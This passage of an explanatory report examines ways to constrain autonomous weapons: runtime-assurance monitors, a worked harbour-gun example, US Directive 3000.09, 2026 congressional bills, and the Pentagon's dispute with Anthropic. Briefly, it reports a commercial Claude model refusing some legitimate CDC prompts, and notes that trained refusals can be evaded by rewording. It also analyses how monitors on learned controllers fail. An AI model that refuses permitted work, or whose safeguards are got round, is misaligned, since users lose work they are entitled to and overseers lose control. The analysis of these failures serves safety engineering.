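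DJI also said that the system had always been educational and never a means of enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with a block that only DJI could lift. The complaints about maps and delays are arguments for a better geofence. DJI could have loaded the official maps and let an official approval unlock the drone automatically. Only the argument about responsibility favours warnings, and it is strongest for pilots who were already careful. A block mainly stops careless people, since a determined attacker can build a drone without one.

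### Runtime assurance

Some rules depend on conditions that can change within a second, such as whether a shot is safe. Engineers enforce these rules with runtime assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify proposes an action. A simple monitor that engineers can verify checks the proposal, or the state of the whole system, against fixed bounds. If the system is about to breach a bound, a switch gives control to a simple, safe controller.

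In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the design to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the name "Simplex architecture". In 2001 Sha described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". The design began as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The Boeing 777 similarly has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the simpler control laws of the older 747.

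The main civil standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually cited as F3269, which its committee wrote with uncrewed aircraft in mind. It requires four verified parts around the complex controller:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data for validity and consistency
- a safety monitor
- a switch, which takes orders only from the monitor and always passes on exactly one source of commands
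- at least one recovery function, the standard's term for the safe controller.

The standard sets an outer boundary that the system must never cross and an inner one, the trigger threshold, where the monitor acts so that the recovery has time to work. Suppose the harbour gun may fire only within a certain sector, its barrel turns at 60 degrees a second, and the monitor needs 0.05 seconds to notice a problem and cut the firing circuit. The barrel can turn 60 × 0.05 = 3 degrees in that time, so the threshold has to be at least 3 degrees inside the edge of the sector. At a range of 1,500 metres, those 3 degrees span a strip about 79 metres wide in which the gun can't fire although the rules allow it.

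A wider margin is safer but triggers more needless recoveries. ASTM therefore wants designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth.

Runtime assurance protects a system only where it has both a working monitor and a working recovery function. Let each *M* be the set of conditions in which one monitor has been proven to detect misbehaviour, and each *R* the set in which one recovery function has been proven to keep the system safe. The covered conditions are

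*D* = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …)

At the harbour, suppose one monitor uses the camera and needs two kilometres of visibility, while another uses the radar and needs waves under a metre. Either monitor is enough on its own, but in fog with high waves neither works. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must then develop another monitor or forbid operation in those conditions.

They also explain that the protective parts need the same level of assurance as the function they constrain. If a failure of the targeting software could kill people, engineers have to verify the monitor to the strictest standard. The effort is worthwhile because the monitor is much smaller than the targeting software. A monitor doesn't excuse bad targeting software, and ASTM warns designers against using runtime assurance that way. It doesn't replace testing either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical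 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes using tests to supply the monitor's thresholds and formal verification to supply the rules it enforces.

### A monitor for the harbour gun

The monitor would run on its own computer and let the gun fire only while all of these conditions hold:

1. By the monitor's own clock, the duty officer activated the gun less than four hours ago.
2. The monitor's own counter shows fewer than twelve engagements.
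3. Sensors on the mount show the barrel at least 3 degrees inside the permitted sector.
4. The radar shows the object over water, within 1,500 metres, below 300 metres and approaching.
5. The line of fire avoids every place where a boat or crewed aircraft might be, and the ferry channel unless the radar and the ferry's broadcast both show it empty.
6. The object broadcasts no aircraft identification signal, or the operator has selected it.
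7. The classifier's score for "hostile drone" is above 0.998, or the operator has approved the shot.
8. The operator's stop control and every sensor have reported within the last 0.2 seconds.

If a condition fails, or the monitor loses power, the firing circuit opens and the gun can't fire. The log records which condition failed.

Eight true-or-false conditions have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Engineers can test all of them, plus the readings near each limit that also need testing, but they could not test every picture the camera might take.

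The navy can trust some of the conditions more than others. The first three depend only on the monitor's clock, its counter and the gun mount, so no false signal from outside can affect them. The next three depend on sensors that an enemy may try to deceive. Condition 7 depends on the classifier or the operator, and the monitor can't check either. If a light aircraft had its transmitter off and the classifier scored it 0.999 as a drone, the monitor would let the gun fire.

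Since the monitor's only safe action is to hold fire, it can limit wrong shots, but it can't reduce missed drones.

### Twelve aircraft that didn't hit the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software on American F-16 fighters, has the best service record of any system with this design. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map. At the last instant before a crash becomes unavoidable, it takes control from the pilot, pulls the aircraft up, and then returns control. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example and treats the pilot as the "unassured function", because even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or unconscious.

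*Auto GCAS*, a page from F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ because one page is older. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures are right and future accidents resemble past ones, it could prevent about 74% of F-16 pilot deaths.

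Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is fairly easy when it is seconds from the ground. The counts don't show how often the system took over unnecessarily. Its designers worked to avoid this, and Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, lists activating only when necessary as a requirement. Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override the system. Uber had a similar problem with false alarms in its test cars and dealt with it by suppressing the brakes for a second.

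However, the rule that Auto GCAS enforces is unusually simple. The ground doesn't move, no pilot wants to hit it, and pulling up is nearly always right. A harbour gun has none of these advantages. The F-16 record therefore shows that runtime assurance can work in service, but not that it would work as well on a gun.

### Shields for learned controllers

Shielding applies the same idea to controllers that learn, often by trial and error. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes it as enforcing safety constraints by monitoring or correcting unsafe actions. A shield can remove the unsafe options and let the learned controller choose among the rest, instead of taking over completely.

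To find the unsafe options, engineers can work backwards:

1. They mark every state that breaks the rule, such as the patrol drone being outside its corridor.
2. They mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. They repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The remaining states are safe, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of them.

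In most of the marked states, the patrol drone is too close to the corridor's edge to stop in time. Suppose it flies at 20 metres a second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 50 metres to stop. If the corridor is 120 metres wide and the shield keeps the drone at least 50 metres from both edges whatever its speed, the drone can use only a 20-metre strip. A better shield would use the drone's current speed. At 10 metres a second the drone needs 15 metres to stop, so it could use a strip 90 metres wide.

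*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the same point about Simplex designs, whose practical value depends on how cautiously engineers estimate the states from which the safe controller can recover. The paper evaluates a monitor for a learned controller that imitates example behaviour. The tests first used simulated equations of motion to validate the switching logic, then a more realistic simulator to analyse how far ahead the monitor had to predict, and finally a real machine.

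*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) implements the design for two deep-learning systems and notes that engineers have to write a new switching rule for each use. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the monitor's check to perception, the software that works out what is around the vehicle. At the harbour, that would mean checking the label "drone" as well as the decision to shoot.

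*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier monitors mostly protect the vehicle itself, for instance from collisions. Its framework checks whether a command would still let the vehicle complete its mission, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. The harbour monitor lacks such a check, so it couldn't keep the gun from using up its twelve engagements on decoys. All of this is research, and none of it has anything like the F-16's years of service.

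### Where the check fails

A monitor that relies on the same data as the controller can make the same mistake. Auto GCAS uses GPS and a terrain database, as AFRL notes, so a large enough position error could cause it to miss a mountain.

Suppose the harbour classifier would cause a wrong shot for 1 object in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those shots. If the two fail independently, a wrong shot gets through for 1 object in 100,000, or about once in 500 days at 200 objects a day. But suppose a fifth of the classifier's errors come from false data that the monitor also accepts. The monitor then misses 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8% of the wrong shots, and a wrong shot gets through about every 24 days. A second copy of the monitor would hardly help, but *Synergistic Simplex* notes that a different algorithm or type of sensor would reduce the overlap between the classifier's errors and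 the monitor's.

Some rules can't be written as conditions that a machine can check. No sensor measures whether civilian harm would be excessive, and no simple test can tell a false murder tip from a true one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* describes this problem in AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. A gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic. Engineers can often substitute a cruder rule that can be checked, such as "send no forms" or "never fire across an occupied channel". The substitute will also block some harmless actions, so people will press for exceptions.

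According to ASTM, one advantage of runtime assurance is that developers can improve the complex controller after certification with few changes to the approval. That is reasonable only if the monitor catches every dangerous error the new version could make. The harbour monitor can miss classification errors because condition 7 uses the classifier's label for an object without checking it, so a retrained classifier still needs new trials.

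An update might also add a test-firing command that reaches the gun without passing through the monitor. Or new radar software might report distances in kilometres instead of metres, and the monitor would then treat every object as within 1,500 metres. The navy should therefore repeat the monitor's tests after an update to any part of the system.

An update to the monitor could remove a limit, as DJI's did. To make that harder, the monitor could reject any update that lacks two digital signatures, one from the base and one from a safety office outside the base commander's control.

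## Which rules bind militaries today?

The law of war binds every armed force, but it doesn't set specific hours, distances or thresholds for autonomous systems. Governments can fill these gaps with policies for their own forces. The United States has had a public policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and in 2026 both the White House and Congress set out to change it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

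The American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which also supplies the usual definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The department issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of both kinds of weapon, and binds only the department's services, commands and agencies.

The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in Weapon Systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

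The harbour gun's four-hour activation and 1,500-metre zone are limits of this kind. The directive doesn't set a maximum duration or area, so a commander who intends to search a whole coast for a week could comply by using a munition that stays on that coast and stops after seven days.

Other duties concern design and testing. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. After the weapon is fielded, they test software changes to check that critical safety features still work.

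The directive is much more specific about testing than about confidence or logging. It sets no confidence threshold and doesn't list what a weapon must record about each shot. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, since a weapon that never fired would have the lowest risk. Somebody therefore still has to decide how many missed drones to accept to avoid one wrong shot.

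### Human judgment without a human in the loop

This policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. It also lets the Pentagon develop and use lethal autonomous weapons that meet its conditions, and the Congressional Research Service corrects news reports that American policy prohibits them.

The misunderstanding probably comes from the word "judgment". A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. People have to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand.

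A duty officer who checks the ferry timetable and then activates the harbour gun for four hours has exercised judgment in this sense, even though the gun will select each drone it fires at. An officer who sends a munition to search for radars might also have exercised judgment, if training and test results gave the officer good reason to predict what it would hit.

There is a decent case for this flexibility, because a rule that a person must approve every shot would make the gun useless against the fast drone, which leaves the operator 3.5 seconds. But a flexible standard also makes violations hard to prove. If the directive required seven seconds for each decision, an inspector could time the operators and report a violation. An inspector can't measure whether judgment was "appropriate" in the same way, so the department ends up deciding whether its own judgment was good enough.

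### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the development review and the under secretary for acquisition in the fielding review. Among other things, they verify that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon's limits match its commander's intentions, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

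Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

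If the harbour gun belonged to the US Navy, it would be exempt from approval by the three officials because it protects a staffed base from drones under an operator's supervision. The navy would still have to test it, carry out a legal review and document why the exemption applied. If the base commander wanted to run it without an operator, the three officials would have to approve that use first.

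The fast drone casts doubt on even the supervised case. An operator who can't check an identification in 3.5 seconds may not be able to end an engagement in time, even with a screen and a stop button. An exemption document should state how much time the operator has.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. An exempt weapon is also exempt from this new review, as long as its new use still fits an exemption. Retraining the harbour classifier would therefore require new tests, but the three officials wouldn't see the results.

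The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. The last exclusion is important because software that draws up a list of targets for officers to approve may not count as a weapon. An American equivalent of the disputed Lavender system could fall outside the directive even if officers spent only 20 seconds reviewing each name. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

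### Waivers and reports to Congress

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but only at the request of one of the officials who would otherwise take part in it. A waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The duties to test the weapon, review its legality and design it for human judgment, which appear elsewhere in the directive, still apply.

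Congress has gradually required more information about these decisions. The Congressional Research Service lists three laws:

- The defence act for fiscal 2024 gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive and explain the reasons.
- The act for 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029.
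- The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

Lawfare, a legal and security publication, adds that the 2026 provision gives Congress some access to the department's legal analysis. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the same act created a steering committee of senior officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI.

An exempt weapon needs no waiver, so the committees receive no waiver notice for it. The harbour gun might still appear in the yearly report, depending on whether the Pentagon counts a supervised gun as a lethal autonomous weapon. A waiver doesn't need the committees' consent. If they object to one, they can hold a hearing, try to cut the weapon's funding or propose a new law, but all three take longer than an urgent deployment.

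### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) until 3 September, 90 days, to update it and ordered a review every year. It isn't clear whether the department met the deadline. Any revision issued since June would replace the 2023 rules, and the 30-day law would require the Pentagon to tell Congress what had changed.

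The memorandum does not specify whether the revision should tighten or loosen the rules. It accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean fewer weapons going to senior review. But it also calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is close to Scharre's point that operators must be able to correct a system. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the order could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

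Its definition of robustness includes performing well outside the intended operating conditions. That is a useful aim for engineers, but it is a risky reason to relax a use limit. Even if the harbour gun did well in some weather nobody had planned for, the navy would need winter trials before relying on it in winter.

Yearly reviews would let the rules keep up with the technology. They would also make the rules less stable for weapons that take several years to develop, because a weapon could be approved for development under one version and for fielding under another. The department has always been able to rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Putting the same words into a statute would remove that freedom, even if it added no new safeguard.

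### What the 2026 bills would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting its defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework in the bill that would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. It would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Republicans on the committee accepted text that came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

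Senator Adam Schiff proposed more detailed rules in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. It would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets.

| Constraint | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's June bill | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use limits | Time, area and other limits that match the commander's intentions | Compliance with the law of war, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | Limits on actions, targets, area and time, which the system can't widen without human authorisation |
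| Doubtful cases | Stop or ask the operator if the weapon can't keep to its limits | Adequate monitoring data for the people in control | Stop until the operator and commander have assessed the problem, with live feedback on data quality |
| Input checks | AI that withstands attacks and spoofing | Tests against opponents who adapt | AI that withstands attacks and spoofing, with cyber tests every quarter |
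| Override | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes for manual control | Procedures to terminate and disable every function, and no new targets for uncrewed platforms that lose their link |
| Logging | Technology and data that staff can audit | Records of target-selection data and logic | Records of target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions |

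Logging would probably change most. Either bill would legally require much of what the harbour gun logs, including the data behind each choice of target. The HALO Act would also require enough detail for investigators to check whether a shot complied with the rules. For a neural network, the recorded "decision logic" might in practice be just the inputs, the scores and the model version.

Both bills would also create a central repository of incidents. The Senate committee's version includes near misses, which are valuable because they should be far more common than fatal errors. If a harbour gun locks on to a student pilot and an operator vetoes the shot, every other base with the same software needs to know. The repository would depend on honest reports, and the Cruise case showed how easily an organisation can omit the most serious part of an incident.

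The Coons–Reed bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would have the Pentagon categorise each system by the level of human judgment needed to limit the risk to its own personnel and to civilians. That could make it easier to check whether the level of human judgment was "appropriate", because an inspector could compare how a unit used a weapon with the weapon's category. The bill would also require a way for people to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

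The HALO Act would withdraw the exemption for base defence if the engagement zone covered a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. A ferry route might well count as essential infrastructure, and the harbour gun would then need senior approval. Reviewers would have to certify that the gun can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings. This change seems sensible, since a staffed base next to a city poses a much greater risk to bystanders than one in a desert.

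The HALO Act's rule on lost links resembles the one suggested for the patrol drone. An uncrewed platform that lost contact couldn't choose new targets, but it could keep attacking a target an operator had already selected. The clause doesn't limit how old that selection may be, so the ferry could have moved beside the boat since. If munitions that circle in search of radars count as uncrewed platforms, the clause could also let an enemy stop their search by jamming the link.

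The HALO Act's definition of "designated commander" could cause trouble. The Act would make this person accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and it defines them as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. Read literally, that could be an admiral who has never seen the harbour. Naming a responsible officer in advance would help investigators, but the duty officer who activated the gun knows more about the ferry.

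The HALO Act also defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement, while the directive uses "select and engage". The word "or" could make the definition cover a missile that identifies targets by itself but attacks only the one an operator has chosen. Such a missile might then lose its exemption as a semi-autonomous weapon. A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, keeps "select and engage".

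Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require the Pentagon to publish its standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, unclassified as far as practicable. It would also require reports to Congress twice a year on the weapons in development or in the field. The Senate committee took substantial parts of its own text from Kelly's bill. In the House, Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require appropriate levels of human command responsibility for both autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems.

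Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see the Senate proposals as steps towards regulation but find important gaps in how they protect civilians. One difficulty is that the HALO Act says testers "may", not must, examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and reject a recommendation. This crucial test ought to be compulsory because, for the harbour gun, it would show whether the operator can actually use the veto against fast drones.

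### Nuclear launch decisions

The Senate committee's bill has one absolute prohibition on military uses of AI in weapons, which bars anyone from using AI or autonomous technology for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The rule for other lethal force is much looser. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the bill as barring its use "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which repeats the directive's flexible phrase.

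The nuclear clause covers only the decision itself. The Arms Control Association points out that the committee didn't include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president could therefore give the order personally while relying on AI for both the attack warning and the list of targets. If the warning were false, a rule about who gives the order would offer little protection, for much the same reason that an operator who sees only a wrong label may approve a wrong shot.

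The HALO Act would go further by keeping people involved in actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, which could include analyzing a warning as well as the launch. The wording closely follows guidance that the Biden administration issued in 2024 with its memorandum on AI and national security. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance, so putting the rule into a statute would matter more than it would have a year earlier.

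### The compromise text of 8 December

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated version of the defence bill. It draws on the bill the committee reported in June and the one the House passed on 22 July. Their announcement doesn't list which of the June bill's rules on autonomous weapons remain, so the version Congress will vote on may differ from the June bill on these rules.

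The compromise text was not yet law when the committees released it, and its rules on autonomy bind nobody until the president signs the bill. The news site MeriTalk explains that both chambers have to pass the negotiated bill before it goes to the president. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) calls the House committee's text the final version, while the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) refers to continuing differences.

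The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) does contain some related sections. One covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, and the harbour gun fits that description if it shares data with other systems. Another covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.

The section titles also include two proposals from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. One covers a central repository of test facilities and a set of regional test hubs, and the other covers protecting weapons against cyber attack. The test facility repository would help a navy find somewhere to test a gun, unlike the Senate committee's incident repository, which would collect failures.

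### The cut to the test office

Much of the work of checking compliance with these rules falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether American weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office sets standards for testing in those conditions, approves test plans for major programmes and decides what data to collect after fielding.

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. But the Senate committee's bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive opponents, and the HALO Act would have it run the incident repository.

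By the rule of three, 1,000 clean trials instead of 3,000 would let the navy rule out only failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. At 200 objects a day, the harbour gun could then misidentify one every 40 hours, compared with one every five days.

The effect could be smaller, because the armed services run many of the trials themselves and the office mainly sets standards and evaluates results. But independent evaluation is hard to replace. A service that wants a weapon quickly has some reason to test it under easy conditions, and fewer evaluators would have time to object. The compromise bill includes a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, but it can't set the budget by itself because Congress provides the money in separate appropriations laws.

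### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Outside the United States, the closest equivalent to the directive's legal review is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also contains the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

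The United States never ratified the protocol, so Article 36 doesn't bind it. But the Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever it intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon is exempt from senior approval. An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval must have a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding.

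Specifications alone are not enough for a legal review of an autonomous weapon. A lawyer who reviews a rifle can assume that it will work the same way next year and that a soldier will choose what to shoot at. For the harbour gun, the lawyer needs to know how often the classifier mistakes light aircraft for drones, and in what weather. The lawyer might find the gun lawful over open water but unlawful over a crowded ferry terminal. A useful review would therefore attach conditions, which the navy would copy into its use statement.

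Article 36 doesn't define when a software update turns an existing weapon into a new one. A state could therefore treat each retraining of a classifier as routine maintenance and never review the weapon again. The American rule is better on this point because it expressly covers modifications, although officials still decide which updates count as modifications.

The larger weakness is that states can keep their reviews secret. The protocol lets each state choose how to conduct its review, doesn't require it to publish the result, and gives no outside body the power to inspect the review. Other countries might therefore be unable to tell whether a navy complied or skipped the review.

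### International commitments and talks

The United States has also promoted voluntary rules. In November 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and the Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states a year later. The endorsers agree to measures such as legal reviews, rigorous testing, training and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this is also in the directive.

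The declaration has no legal force, so a state that endorses it and then fields an untested gun has broken a promise but not the law. Neither China nor Russia was among the 58 states that endorsed it. The list may still give a small navy without its own policy a starting point, and allies who plan to share a harbour can ask each other whether they follow it.

Talks on binding rules began in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the United States doesn't support one. The ICRC has proposed a treaty that combines bans and restrictions, but it has not been adopted.

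The convention's members work by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others accept. They were due to consider autonomous weapons at a review conference in November 2026. Whatever they agreed there, no protocol on these weapons can be in force yet, because under the convention a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have consented to it. A protocol binds only the states that consent to it.

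### Who checks, and what a breach costs

| Instrument | Who checks compliance | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war, including Article 36 | Mostly each state itself, and sometimes a court | Compensation by the state, and prosecution if somebody committed a war crime |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior Pentagon officials, lawyers and the test office | Refusal to approve the weapon, new tests or military discipline |
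| NSPM-11 | The White House and the heads of agencies | Pressure or new orders within the government |
| Laws on reports and waivers | The defence committees in Congress | Hearings, funding cuts or stricter laws |
| Political Declaration | The endorsing states | Criticism from other states |

Suppose an American base commander runs the harbour gun without an operator, and it shoots down a student pilot during a war. The commander would have broken the directive by using the weapon outside its exemption without approval. The Pentagon could withdraw the gun and discipline the commander, and its own staff would decide whether to do either.

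The pilot's family would have much weaker legal grounds. By its own terms, NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A breach of the directive probably wouldn't give the family a claim either, because the directive is an internal order. Another government could argue that the United States had failed to take feasible precautions under the law of war, and the missing operator would be good evidence. To prove its case, that government would need the log, which the US Navy holds.

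## May a supplier forbid uses to a military customer?

Governments write most of the rules for their armed forces, but a company that sells them software may want to add its own. In 2026 a dispute over such rules between the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024.

### How a supplier can limit use

Suppose a company supplies the software agent that keeps the harbour's list of expected flights, and doesn't want the navy to let it choose targets for the gun.

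| Means | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The navy promises not to use the agent for targeting, and the company can sue or end the contract over a breach | The base is secret, so the company never learns of the breach |
| Usage policy | The navy accepts the company's standard list of forbidden uses | The two sides read a general phrase differently |
| Trained refusal | The model declines to choose targets | It also declines a harmless request, or somebody rewords the request |
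| Hosting and updates | The model runs on the company's computers, so the company can cut off access | The navy runs its own copy, and the company can only withhold the next version |

Usage policies are common among AI vendors, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article from the law firm Wiley. Their effect depends on who runs the model. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin writes that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the equivalent safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon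 has installed it. Apart from what the model learned in training, the only remaining limit was the usage policy, which Lin calls "a purely contractual limit".

Trained refusals can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A gun crew can't wait for such a fix the way a hospital laboratory usually can.

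### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. With those restrictions in place, the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

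That autumn, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He said the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models fail, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

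The Pentagon saw this as a company trying to control military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

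Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

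Michael set out the security case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that this referred to a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

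The claim about disabling Claude did badly in court. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't reach an installed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The complaint about telephone calls is stronger, because an exception that needs a supplier's consent during an operation would give the supplier a part in the decision.

### Two courts, two answers

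The government took four measures, which differ in scope.

| Measure | Effect | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order | Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
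| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Excludes Anthropic from the Pentagon procurements that law covers | An appeals court upheld it |

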